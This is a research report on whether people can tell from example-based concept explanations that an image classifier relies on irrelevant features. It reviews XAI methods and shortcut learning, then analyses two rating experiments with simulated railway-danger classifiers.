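# Whether people can tell from example-based explanations that an AI model uses irrelevant features

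## What example-based explanations show, and what it means to use an irrelevant feature

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into categories. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from their internal numbers. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore build methods to help explain these decisions. One kind, the example-based explanation, shows other inputs, usually images from the dataset, that the model treats as similar to the image it has just classified. If these images all share a detail that should not matter, the model may depend on that detail, and a person who studies the images may notice this before the model fails.

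*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) uses an example from railway safety. A classifier labels a photograph of a person close to railway tracks "dangerous", and five other photographs serve as the explanation. Each shows a person close to the tracks, which is reassuring because that is a good reason to call a scene dangerous. But each also shows the same background. A viewer may take this for precision, or may suspect that the verdict depends on the place and that the model would miss the same danger a few kilometres down the line. The experiment used a simulated AI, with decisions and explanations that Müller and Klausing made themselves and presented as a model's, whereas real methods have to find the images automatically.

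### How a method picks the images

A neural network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces a number, called its activation, in response to the image. A model treats two images as similar when they produce nearly the same activations in a layer, because the later layers then process them almost identically.

The simplest method runs every image in the dataset through the network and keeps the few that most activate a chosen unit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works when the unit is a filter that scans the whole picture, producing one activation per position. Adding up these activations favours images in which a pattern occurs in many places, while taking only the highest favours images with one small, strongly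 activating region, which people may find harder to interpret.

Sorting images by activation shows which ones excite a unit, but not whether the unit affected a particular decision. To find this out, Achtibat and colleagues start with the score for the predicted category, divide it among the units in the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeat the division layer by layer. (If the inputs to a unit add up to 10 and 6 of that came from one unit below, that lower unit gets 60% of the score.) They also use these shares to choose the example images, because a unit can respond strongly to an image without influencing the classification. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, they found four filters that respond to buttons and keys. For pictures of remote controls, the filters for round buttons supported the classification "remote control", while a filter for keyboard layouts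 counted against it. The remaining filter was also active but had no influence. A method that used activation alone could present all four as reasons for the classification. After choosing the images, the program can mask everything except the region that contributed.

Illustrating a single unit does not always make sense. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows a unit in the network GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and cars, so its top images have no common theme. Many methods therefore look for directions, which are weighted combinations of units. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) collects all images that the model has assigned to a category, including those it assigned wrongly, and cuts them into crops. It records the activations in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per unit, and approximates A by the product of two much smaller tables without negative entries,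 A ≈ UWᵀ. W contains a small number of directions, and U contains how strongly each crop expresses each direction. The crops that express a direction most strongly are used to illustrate it. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) still describes the procedure this way.

For the category "chain saw" and the network ResNet50V2, the crops showed the engine, the saw blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. Only the engine and the blade are parts of a chain saw. However, finding jeans does not establish that the classification depends on them. A concept that makes sense to people may not influence the model's output, so Fel and colleagues separately estimate how much the output changes with each direction.

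Explanations of this sort are concept-based, which means they describe a decision in terms of properties the model represents and show each property with a set of example images, a label or both. In this report, "concept images" are the set of images that represents what the model detected in the classified image. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reviews the alternatives. Some methods trace a decision to individual training images, and they closely resemble concept-based explanations once someone groups those images by theme. A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that changes the model's decision. The best-known alternative is the saliency map, a picture that highlights the image regions that most influenced the output.

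A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced a model, but not what about that part mattered. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a model that estimates age from faces. The map highlights the eyes in three faces of very different ages. The concept images narrow this down to large irises for the small child, more visible white of the eye for the young adult, and heavy wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest. In an example from Fel and colleagues, a ResNet50 network labelled an astronaut on the moon a "shovel". The saliency map could only mark regions of the photograph, while the crops pointed to dirt and to ski pants, the sort of clothing people wear to clear snow from a driveway. The crops let a viewer at least guess why the network made the mistake.

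### Relevant to the task, used by the model

A feature is relevant if it should matter for the task and irrelevant if it should not. People judge this from what they know about the task. A feature is used if it changes the model's output, whether or not it should. Achtibat and colleagues call the shares of the score described above "relevance", but these shares measure use, so a watermark can have high relevance in their sense and still be irrelevant to what the photograph shows.

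Concept images give evidence about which features a model uses. A feature is retained when all the concept images share it with the classified image, and varied when only some do. Ideally, a method retains the features the model uses and varies the rest, which gives four combinations for the railway scene.

| | The model uses the feature | The model does not use the feature |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevant** (distance to the tracks) | Retained: every image shows a person close to the tracks. The model works as intended. | Varied: some people are close, others far away. The model ignores something that matters. |
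| **Irrelevant** (scene background) | Retained: every image shows the same background. This is the flaw to find. | Varied: the backgrounds differ. The verdict should hold in new places. |

Close resemblance between the concept images and the classified image is therefore a good sign in the upper row but a bad sign in the lower one, so a viewer who checks only for resemblance will get the lower row wrong. *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (Müller, 2025) gives another example, in which children play soccer beside the tracks. Concept images of children playing various games beside the tracks leave out a detail but keep the danger, while images of soccer in all sorts of places leave out the danger.

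The table simplifies how real models behave, and explanations can also misreport what a model does. A model can rely on a feature to a greater or lesser degree. Achtibat and colleagues found that many photographs of safes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, carry a watermark, and that several filters in the VGG-16 model responded to its thin white lettering. When they switched off the twenty filters most involved, one after another, they found that the watermark helped the model recognise the safe but wasn't decisive. One of these filters also responded to the thin white lines of puma whiskers and spider webs, so the same filter can respond to a feature that is irrelevant in one category and relevant in another.

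Relevance is not always obvious either. Müller and Klausing treat the background as irrelevant because they took all their pictures at one railway testing facility, where it varied only superficially. They add that in real traffic the surroundings help predict danger, and that train drivers draw inferences from them that a layperson presumably cannot.

### Shortcuts and overfitting

The standard example of an irrelevant feature affecting a model's output is a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports results from ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service. For a cow on a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but not "cow". For another seaside picture, the labels included "mammal" but not "cow".

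Three photographs are weak evidence, so the main experiment in the paper used camera traps, which are fixed cameras that animals trigger as they pass. Beery and colleagues trained Inception-v3, a standard classifier at the time, on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. It misclassified 19% of the animals in new pictures from those locations and 41% in pictures from nine other locations. The background probably explains only part of this gap. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, which removes most of the scenery, the errors fell to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. New locations also differ in lighting, cameras and angles. *WildIng* (2026) still uses the data, together with photographs from the African savanna, to test wildlife models across regions.

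Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, explain how such dependence arises. If nearly all cows in the training data stand on grass, a model that detects grass will do well, and nothing in the data marks grass as irrelevant. They demonstrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to go by position, so it scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the shapes changed places. A more consequential case is a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from others. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly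 well from how common it was there.

A shortcut is an irrelevant feature that a model uses instead of the relevant ones because the two went together in the training data. Müller and Klausing distinguish it from overfitting, in which the model uses irrelevant details in addition to relevant features and so fails on new cases. Geirhos and colleagues instead say that a model overfits if its rule works on the training images but fails on new images of the same kind, whereas a shortcut works on both and fails only when the circumstances change. Müller and Klausing's distinction can be seen directly in the concept images. If the model overfits, the images retain both the distance to the tracks and the background, whereas if it uses a shortcut, they retain the background while the distance varies.

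### What five matching backgrounds are worth

A repeated background is stronger evidence that the model uses it when the background would rarely repeat if the model ignored it. The following arithmetic illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose the dataset contains four equally common backgrounds and the model ignores them. Each concept image then matches the background of the classified image with probability 1/4, and all five match with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 0.001, so coincidence is a poor explanation for five matches. If instead 90% of the dataset shares one background and the classified image has it, all five match with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, even though the model still ignores the background.

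This difference greatly affects what a viewer should conclude about the model. Suppose a viewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the model uses the background, and that a model which does so always produces five matches. Seeing five matches should raise that estimate to about 99% in the balanced dataset but only to about 16% in the lopsided one, even though the pictures are exactly the same.

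Coarse details are more likely to match by chance. A feature with two equally common values, such as sunny or overcast, matches in all five images by chance once in 32 cases. A viewer who checks ten independent details like this will find at least one such coincidence about 27% of the time.

A balanced dataset does not remove the problem either, because the concept images are not a random sample of it. If the model uses only the distance to the tracks, the method will retrieve pictures of people close to the tracks, and the result depends on how common the background is among those pictures. If 90% of them come from one site, the figure is 0.59 again, however varied the rest of the dataset is. *Feature Visualization* makes the general point that dataset examples can show things that merely correlate with what activates a unit.

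The same model can therefore receive different explanations from different collections of images. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained a ResNet18 scene classifier using two image collections whose contents people had labelled. The explanation for "hockey arena" named a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with one collection, and a plaything and a road with the other. Of 123 units, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. The researchers suspect that the explanations differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other. They recommend using a collection that resembles the model's training data.

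A similar effect occurs in language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) reports that the sentences that most strongly activate a unit of the model BERT can suggest one simple concept in one dataset and something else in another. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) therefore gives more weight to a pattern that holds across a diverse collection of text.

To know for certain whether a model uses a feature, one has to change the feature and observe the output. Yeh and colleagues describe such a test for pictures of objects with a printed caption, in which the model is given only the object or only the caption to see which one it needs. Five concept images can justify running this test but cannot replace it, especially for a viewer who does not know what the dataset contains.

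### From the pictures to a lower rating

To hold a repeated background against a model, a viewer must take four steps:

1. notice that the background repeats;
2. infer that the model uses it;
3. judge that it is irrelevant to the task;
4. mark the model down for it.

A viewer can fail at each step separately. It is easy to notice an identical background that appears five times, but Müller and Klausing point out that real repetition would be subtler, for example when all the images come from rural areas or from sunny days and no scene appears twice. The base rates above make it harder to infer that the model uses the repeated feature. Judging that the feature is irrelevant takes knowledge of the task, and a viewer who makes that judgment may still regard the repetition as a harmless extra, or even as a sign of thoroughness.

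Experiments differ in how many of these steps they test. A participant who rates a model has to take all four, so an unchanged rating does not show which step failed. Naming the features a model uses requires only the first two. When experimenters point out one suspicious detail and ask whether it affected the decision, participants have much less to notice for themselves. In forward prediction, people see explanations and then predict the model's output on new inputs, which they can do well without considering whether the model should work that way.

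## A first rating experiment: precise, general and wrong examples in railway scenes

The example of children playing soccer beside the tracks comes from an experiment that Müller published in 2025. It tested how people rate a model when its concept images match the classified image closely, match it only loosely, or are wrong. Thirty-three participants saw railway photographs that a simulated AI had labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous", along with concept images for each decision, and rated the AI from 0 to 100. They also wrote what the concept images showed and why they chose their rating, which gives some idea of where viewers go wrong.

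The experiment belongs to XRAISE, a project that the German Federal Railway Authority funds from 2024 to 2026. TU Dresden (2023) describes its aim as using explainable AI to improve the safety evaluation of AI algorithms. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three earlier experiments in which a simulated AI highlighted people near the tracks and sometimes missed one. Participants' ratings of the AI depended most on where the missed person was in relation to the tracks. Müller and Klausing point out that participants knew the system only had to detect people and could not judge danger. Participants still gave it lower ratings when it missed someone in danger. They seem to have rated the system by what they themselves considered important in the scene.

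### Five kinds of concept images

Müller made all the concept images by hand. Each set had five snippets from other railway pictures, usually showing just a person and the tracks. The snippets could match the classified photograph in the person's relation to the tracks, which Müller treated as most relevant, and in the person's action, which she presumed to be less relevant. For a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, the five types were as follows.

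| Type | What the five snippets show | Relation to the tracks | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on the tracks | Retained | Retained |
| Generalisation | People on the tracks, some walking and some standing | Retained | Varied |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | Retained | The same wrong action in every snippet |
| Wrong relation | People walking on the tracks, next to them, across them or away from them | Varied | Retained |
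| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans, or people in dark coats | Missing | Varied |

When the action is wrong, all five snippets show the same action, but a different one from the photograph, as if the model systematically mistook walking for standing. A generalisation, in which the action varies between snippets, suggests that the model ignores the action and would recognise the danger whatever the person was doing on the tracks.

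Müller combined each of six scenes, including walking towards the tracks and sitting on a platform bench, with all five types and both verdicts. This gave 6 × 5 × 2 = 60 trials, each with its own photograph. The simulated AI therefore labelled people on the tracks "not dangerous" as often as "dangerous", so participants were bound to disagree with many of its verdicts.

In each trial, participants first saw the photograph with the verdict and indicated whether the AI had decided correctly. The next screen showed the photograph again, with a coloured overlay on the people to mark the areas the AI had supposedly attended to. The five snippets appeared beside it, under the heading "Concept: This is what the AI has seen". Participants used a slider to answer "How well has the AI done its job?", then typed a short label for the concept and a reason for their rating.

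An instruction video explained that, when giving a rating, participants could consider whether the verdict was correct, how well the snippets matched the photograph, and how well the snippets matched the verdict. Participants could weigh these as they liked, so the ratings in this experiment reflect several judgments, not only opinions of the features the model uses.

Müller had reasons to expect that people would appreciate generalisation. According to Action Identification Theory, a psychological account of how people describe behaviour, they usually prefer more abstract descriptions, such as "being on tracks" over "balancing on tracks". Earlier studies had also found that people describe groups of images more abstractly than single images. On the other hand, images tend to encourage narrower categories than words do, and a viewer has to work out a generalisation by comparing several snippets.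 Müller made four predictions:

1. Generalisations would receive ratings as high as those for precise concept images.
2. Generalisations would receive higher ratings than wrong actions.
3. Generalisations would receive higher ratings than wrong relations.
4. Irrelevant concept images would receive the lowest ratings. Generalisations would do better than this baseline, but wrong relations would not.

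### Generalising over the action earned no more than getting it wrong

The ratings contradicted the first two predictions. Precise concept images averaged 62.8 points and generalisations 54.8, a statistically significant difference. Wrong actions averaged 56.6, which was not significantly different from generalisations. An experiment with 33 people cannot show that two conditions are exactly equal, but this one showed no sign of the advantage that Müller had predicted for generalisation.

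The average rating fell to 39.9 for wrong relations and to 31.9 for irrelevant concept images. Varying the relation to the tracks lowered ratings by 22.9 points compared with the precise type, almost three times as much as varying the action (8.0 points). This supports the third prediction and most of the fourth. However, Müller had expected wrong relations and irrelevant concept images to do equally badly, but wrong relations did significantly better overall.

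These averages hide large differences between trials in which participants agreed with the verdict and trials in which they disagreed.

| Concept images | Overall | Agreed with "dangerous" | Agreed with "not dangerous" | Disagreed with "dangerous" | Disagreed with "not dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 62.8 | 90.8 | 86.5 | 40.7 | 33.1 |
| Generalisation | 54.8 | 78.5 | 76.3 | 38.5 | 25.7 |
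| Wrong action | 56.6 | 81.3 | 74.7 | 37.4 | 33.1 |
| Wrong relation | 39.9 | 65.9 | 48.9 | 21.7 | 23.0 |
| Irrelevant | 31.9 | 44.3 | 50.5 | 18.3 | 14.4 |

The overall figures weight the four combinations equally, which is why even the precise type averages only 62.8. For precise concept images, participants gave the AI 90.8 points when they agreed with the verdict "dangerous" and 40.7 when they disagreed with it.

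### Agreement with the verdict moved ratings more than the explanation did

Averaged over all types and both verdicts, agreement made a difference of about 41 points, compared with about 31 between the best and worst concept images. Müller reports significance tests only for effects that involve the type of concept image, but the 41-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ratings of 90.8 and 40.7 are hard to compare directly because the scenes also differ. Participants who agreed that a scene was dangerous were mostly looking at people on or near the tracks, while those who rejected that verdict were more likely to be looking at people on a platform. A fairer comparison takes only scenes that participants considered dangerous and varies the AI's verdict. For precise concept images, the AI then received 90.8 points if it called the scene dangerous and 33.1 if it called it harmless.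 For scenes that participants considered harmless, it received 86.5 points if it called the scene harmless and 40.7 if it called it dangerous. Agreement therefore mattered a great deal even when the scenes were similar.

Agreement with the AI's verdict affected ratings so much that a bad explanation could score higher than a good one. When participants agreed that a scene was not dangerous, they gave the AI 50.5 points even if the snippets shared only a detail such as pink clothing with the photograph. They gave it only 33.1 points for precise concept images if they thought it had overlooked a danger. This is reasonable if the question is how well the AI did its job, since a correct verdict is part of the job. But it makes the rating poor at revealing shortcuts, because a model that uses a shortcut gives correct verdicts until the circumstances change. An assessor who looks only at overall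 ratings could easily prefer a model that is right for bad reasons to one that makes more mistakes but uses the relevant features.

Participants also distinguished less finely between explanations when they disagreed with the verdict. When they agreed, they rated the AI 12.3 points lower for generalisations than for precise concept images if the verdict was "dangerous", and 10.2 points lower if it was "not dangerous". When they disagreed, the ratings for precise concept images, generalisations and wrong actions did not differ significantly. For dangers that the AI had supposedly overlooked, participants rated only the irrelevant type lower than the others. Participants may have lost interest in the details of an explanation once they considered the verdict wrong, or the low ratings may have left less room for differences.

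Participants rated wrong relations higher than irrelevant concept images overall, but not when the verdict was "not dangerous". When they agreed with that verdict, wrong relations received 48.9 points, about the same as clothing and other surface features. This may be because snippets with varied relations to the tracks include people in danger. Someone who sees such pictures used to explain a harmless scene may conclude that the model also treats dangerous scenes as harmless, which is a worse mistake than a false alarm. Participants did sometimes mention in their reasons that the snippets were more or less dangerous than the photograph.

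### What participants saw in the snippets

The labels help to separate what participants noticed from what they considered a fault in the model. Müller analysed the labels of 31 people, leaving out two who had described the classified photographs instead of the snippets. Relations to the tracks appeared in 76.7% of the labels, actions in 39.1%, and surface features such as clothing in 8.6%. This emphasis on relations is unusual, since people rarely mention locations or spatial relations when they describe images. The participants evidently knew that a person's position relative to the tracks was important in this task.

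But a label can mention an important feature without describing what the snippets have in common. In the wrong-relation condition, the action was the same in all five snippets and in the photograph, while the relation to the tracks varied. If concept images retain the features that a model uses, the right label for the example in the table is "walking". Yet only 37.1% of the labels in this condition contained an action, and 87.1% contained a relation. Some participants may have found a looser relation that covered all the snippets, such as being near the tracks, or may have mentioned the relation because it varied. Müller counted only whether a label contained a type of information, so we can't tell these cases apart. Still, the percentages suggest that many people described the feature they cared about and left out the one that was constant.

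The wrong-action condition supports this. All five snippets showed the same action, but only 35.1% of the labels mentioned any action, about as many as for generalisations (36.8%), where the actions differed. Repeating an action five times was therefore not enough to make most people write it down. Labels mentioned actions more often (55.6%) for precise concept images, where the snippets matched the photograph in both the action and the relation to the tracks. Participants differed greatly, and some hardly ever mentioned actions. The instructions asked for a word or a short phrase, which may have led people to omit an action they had noticed.

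The irrelevant type is the closest this experiment comes to a planted irrelevant feature. Its low ratings may not mean that people recognised the flaw, since only 41.9% of the labels mentioned a surface feature and some participants just wrote "person" or "man". In their reasons, participants usually pointed out that the snippets showed no tracks. They could have given the AI a low rating because this relevant feature was missing, without realising that all the people wore blue jeans.

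When explaining their ratings, participants referred to the verdict in 74.4% of trials and to the concept in 87.7%. The most common specific reason was the relation to the tracks (12.9%), compared with 4.5% for the action. These percentages are low partly because Müller did not count general remarks on quality. People who liked a concept often wrote only that it fitted, while those who disliked one tended to explain what was wrong.

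In 7.2% of trials, participants commented on how closely the snippets matched the photograph, usually complaining that the match was too imprecise and never that it was too precise. A further 4.2% of the reasons concerned how similar the snippets were to one another, and most of these were complaints that the snippets varied too much. Some participants wanted a closer match than the precise type was designed to provide. They rated the AI lower because the photograph showed a man while the snippets included women, children or workers, or because some snippets showed a platform and the photograph did not.

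### Why generalisation brought no advantage

Müller considers three explanations. Participants may not have noticed that the actions varied, they may have thought that similar images should be as similar as possible, or the precise concept images may already have contained as much generalisation as people wanted.

Few labels included actions, which supports the idea that participants didn't notice the variation. Müller cites the complaints about heterogeneity, which she describes as frequent, as evidence against this idea. But they made up 4.2% of the reasons and show only that some people sometimes noticed variation, which need not have been in the actions. The ratings are better evidence against it. Precise concept images scored 6.2 points higher than wrong actions, but should have done no better if nobody had noticed the actions. Participants probably noticed the actions in some trials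 and overlooked them in others.

People who noticed the variation may have disliked it because they believed the images should be as similar as possible. Participants knew that the AI was supposed to pick similar images, so they may have checked how well it had done this. The heading above the snippets may have encouraged them, since a person who reads that the AI "has seen" people standing, when the photograph shows someone walking, can easily take this for an error. The same belief helps to explain why generalisations did no better than wrong actions. Generalisations match the photograph in some snippets but lack uniformity, while wrong actions are uniform but do not match, and the two defects may have lowered ratings by about the same amount. Researchers often make the same assumption when they treat coherence as a mark of a good explanation. Müller suggests telling participants about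 overfitting and robustness (the ability to keep working when circumstances change) to see whether they would then value variation more.

The remaining explanation concerns how much the snippets varied. Even the precise ones differed from the photograph in the person's identity and clothing, the place and the time of day. They all showed walking, but not the same phase of a step. People might object to snippets in which everyone has the left foot raised at an angle of 45°, because "walking" is a more natural level of description. Müller's experiment included no such concept images, so it could not reveal an aversion to excessive precision. The lack of complaints about too much precision also means less, because participants had little occasion to make them.

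This limits how far the result can be generalised. *The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, a 2026 conference abstract by Müller, concludes from the same pattern of ratings that people may expect AI systems to be "maximally precise". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that people preferred snippets with the same action to snippets with varied actions. Their preference might level off or reverse if the snippets were even more similar to the photograph.

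All three explanations make the debatable assumption that participants should have valued the generalisations more highly. Müller and Klausing acknowledge that ignoring a person's action can be a problem when judging danger, so the action is not irrelevant. Someone walking across the tracks may be gone in a moment, while someone sitting on them may stay. Train drivers pay attention to people's actions, body language and apparent intentions. A model that disregards all this could well deserve a lower rating, in which case the participants were partly right. Their equal treatment of generalisations and wrong actions is harder to defend, because a model that systematically confuses standing with walking is wrong about what is in the picture. However, if both actions are equally dangerous on the tracks, the mistake does not change the model's verdict.

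### Limits of the design

The generalisations varied different aspects of the scenes. Müller varied the action for the person walking on the tracks, but in other scenes varied the reason why someone could not see the train, whether a person was already on the tracks or would be there in two steps, or the surroundings. For instance, a person standing on a platform could be matched with people who were far from the tracks somewhere else. Participants complained about such changes of surroundings, so part of the eight-point difference between precise concept images and generalisations may be unrelated to actions.

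Müller compared a varied action with a consistently wrong one, but she tested the relation to the tracks only in varied form. The experiment therefore also cannot show whether people distinguish a model that ignores this relation from one that always gets it wrong. They might do so for a feature they care about, even though they did not for the action.

The participants came from the university's volunteer pool and had no special railway knowledge, so train drivers or safety assessors might give actions more weight. The participants also did not evaluate a real system. Müller made the snippets by hand, which let her control what they had in common, but a real method would be unlikely to produce such tidy types, and she notes that no suitable methods yet existed for abstract categories such as danger. Existing methods for classifying objects often show several sets of concept images for one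 decision, and viewers who saw one set for the tracks and another for the action might judge variation differently. A written label such as "being on tracks" could also help viewers see what varied snippets have in common.

The snippets in the irrelevant condition repeated a surface feature but also left out the tracks, so participants could reject them without noticing the repetition. This is the experiment's main weakness as a test of whether people detect irrelevant features. To find out whether people object to overfitting, an experiment has to vary the relevant relation and the irrelevant detail independently, as Müller and Klausing did with the scene background.

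## A second rating experiment: the same background in every example

In Müller and Klausing's 2026 experiment, 59 participants rated a simulated AI that classified photographs of railway trespassers as dangerous or not. Across the concept images, the researchers kept each of four features the same or varied it, independently of the others. The person's distance to the tracks, direction and action matter for danger, while the scene background does not. The same background could therefore appear in every image alongside the relevant features, a case that the clothing snippets in Müller's earlier experiment did not cover.

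### Sixteen combinations and a warning

Four features, each either retained or varied, give 2⁴ = 16 combinations, from concept images that retain all four to concept images that vary all four. With 128 trials, each combination can occur eight times. To measure the effect of one feature, the researchers can compare all trials that retain it with all trials that vary it. The other three features are retained and varied equally often in both groups, so a difference in ratings between repeated and varied backgrounds cannot come from the person's distance or action.

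The design also separates distance and direction, which Müller had combined in the "relation to the tracks". The ratings can therefore show whether viewers care more about where a person is or where they are heading.

The sixteen combinations include the patterns for overfitting (all four features retained), a shortcut (only the background retained), and the ideal (only the background varies).

In the instructions, Müller and Klausing told participants that concept images can be too similar, gave an example, and explained that too much similarity casts doubt on an AI's robustness. Müller had proposed such a warning after the earlier experiment.

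This was an easy test because participants had been warned and a retained background was conspicuous, with the same scene appearing again and again. If people do not mark a model down for a repeated background under these conditions, they are unlikely to do so without a warning and when the similarity is harder to see. However, the experiment cannot show whether the warning had any effect, because no group rated the same images without it.

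### Three things the background could have done

If participants applied the warning, they should have rated the AI lower when the background repeated. Lower ratings would have been easy to interpret, because participants would give them only if they completed all four steps, from noticing the repetition to marking the AI down.

The opposite result, higher ratings for repeated backgrounds, would have suggested that viewers value resemblance for its own sake, as some participants in the earlier experiment seemed to.

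Equal ratings would have been the hardest result to interpret, because they would not show at which step viewers stopped. They could also occur if viewers had strong opinions but about as many liked the repetition as disliked it.

### The ratings

| Feature | Retained | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
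| Scene background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

Participants rated the AI higher when it retained the distance, the direction or the action, and distance mattered most. Ratings were only 1.4 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, when the background was repeated. This difference was not statistically significant (p = .100). A difference at least this large would occur in about one experiment in ten even if the background had no effect on average.

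Novices evidently considered a person's distance from the tracks more telling than what the person was doing, as in the earlier experiment, and the scenery least important of the four features. This ranking makes sense, so they knew at least roughly what was relevant. But the ratings show no sign that they used this knowledge to mark the AI down for relying on irrelevant features. If they had reasoned as the instructions suggested, three of the differences would have been positive and one negative.

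Of the 59 participants, 40 were indifferent to the background, 14 preferred it repeated and 5 preferred it varied. The small average therefore doesn't come from two large groups with opposite preferences cancelling each other out. If people with a preference were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least this lopsided among 19 people would still occur about 6% of the time, so the figures only hint that people with a preference tend to favor repetition. Fewer than one in ten participants preferred a varied background, which is what the instructions recommended.

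### Repetition was harmless when all else was right, and welcome when the distance was wrong

The averages in the table combine trials where the rest of the explanation was good with trials where it was bad. Müller and Klausing therefore also examined interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another.

When the concept images retained all three relevant features, participants rated the model about as highly with a repeated background as without one, and the difference was not significant. This comparison isolates the effect of overfitting because the two sets of images differ only in whether the model also seems to use the background.

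When the person's distance varied, participants preferred the repeated background. Müller and Klausing conclude from this that participants even encouraged shortcuts. Participants may have felt that if the AI could not get the person's distance right, it should at least recognise the scene.

"Encouraged" needs some qualification, because a model with a shortcut was still rated poorly in absolute terms. Adding the effects in the table, varying distance, direction and action together lowers the rating by 11.6 + 8.2 + 6.2 = 26 points, though this sum is rough because the effects interact. A repeated background can offset only a small part of this. An assessor who went by such ratings would therefore probably still reject a model that uses only the scenery, but for an incomplete reason, namely that it doesn't use the distance. The overfitting model is more worrying, because its concept images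 contain everything the assessor hopes to see, so nothing in the rating would count against it.

Which model participants should have preferred when the relevant features varied is also debatable. If the images still share, say, the direction and the action, the better choice is clearly a model that uses these two features without the background, because it is more likely to work elsewhere. If all three relevant features vary, participants must choose between a model that uses the background and one that apparently uses none of the four features. Neither model is good enough to use, and a viewer who rates the one with a recognisable basis for its decisions slightly higher has not made an obvious mistake.

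### How much a missing difference can prove

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, points out that researchers often wrongly conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. The experiment may have been too imprecise to detect an effect that exists. Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues (2025), in *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*, give the same warning and recommend looking at the range of differences consistent with the data.

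For the background, the 95% confidence interval estimated from the published figures runs from roughly −0.3 to 3.1 points, where positive numbers favour the repeated background. With 59 participants, a two-sided p of .100 corresponds to a difference of about 1.67 standard errors, which makes the standard error about 0.84 points.

This interval lies mostly above zero, whereas a clear preference for varied backgrounds would lie well below it. The data nearly rule out such a preference. On average, participants are very unlikely to have lowered their ratings for a repeated background by more than a third of a point, and they may well have raised them by two or three points. The result is therefore stronger evidence than "not significant" suggests that people did not mark the AI down for repetition, but weaker evidence that they were indifferent to it.

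An equivalence test checks for indifference directly. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and checks whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin on both sides of zero. Here the interval runs from about 0 to 2.8 points, so the background would count as having practically no effect with a margin of three points, but not with a margin of two. Schubert and colleagues caution that choosing a margin after the fact makes the test less stringent, and they advise reporting several margins. Whatever the margin, the effect of the background was much smaller than that of the distance, and probably no more than half that of the action.

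The evidence for the interactions is weaker. In *Hidden Multiplicity in Exploratory Multiway ANOVA*, Cramer, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues (2014) describe a problem with analyses that cross several factors. An analysis with k factors tests each factor and each combination of factors, for a total of 2ᵏ − 1 tests. If there are no real effects, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows from 14% with two factors to about 54% with four. Cramer and colleagues reviewed six psychology journals and found that almost half of the articles from 2010 used such analyses, and only about 1% of those corrected for the number of tests.

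Müller and Klausing analysed their ratings with five factors, which makes 31 tests. If none of the effects existed, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 80%. The effects of distance, direction and action are too large and too orderly to be false alarms. But 15 of the 31 tests concern interactions between the background and other factors. If none of these interactions existed, at least one of the 15 tests would still come out significant about 54% of the time. The interactions that involve the most features have p values between .039 and .046, just under the usual limit of .05. The simplest correction divides this limit by the number of tests, which gives about .0016, and none of the interactions with the background has a p value that low.

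This correction may be too strict. Cramer and colleagues explain that a researcher who tests a single hypothesis fixed in advance does not need it, and there are good reasons to be interested in how the background combines with the distance in particular. An experiment with this comparison as its main prediction could settle the matter. Until then, the preference for repeated backgrounds when the distance varied is plausible but unconfirmed. The finding that raters did not penalize overfitting does not depend on this preference, because the overall ratings already show no penalty.

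### What participants could reasonably conclude

Participants rated how well the AI had done its job. They were not asked which features it used or whether it would work at another site. An overfitting model does its job well as long as the surroundings stay the same, so a participant could suspect that it used the background and still give it a high rating for the case at hand. The instructions had linked similarity to robustness, but participants had to decide for themselves how much robustness should affect their rating.

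Participants also did not know how common each background was in the dataset, which made it hard to tell whether a repeated background reflected the model or just the collection of images. All the photographs came from one railway testing facility. Müller and Klausing do not name their dataset, but a set from the same research project shows how narrow such collections can be. In *RailGoerl24*, Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues (2025) describe 61 video sequences they recorded at a test centre in Görlitz on a single day in April 2024. The sequences contain 12,205 annotated frames, about 200 per sequence, spaced 0.6 seconds apart.

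In a collection like this, the image most similar to a given frame will often be its neighbour from the same video, so a real explanation method could easily return five pictures with the same background even for a model that ignores backgrounds. Tagiew and colleagues avoided a different shortcut by leaving the actors' faces unblurred, since a model might otherwise learn to detect blurred patches instead of people, but they did not remove the shared scenery.

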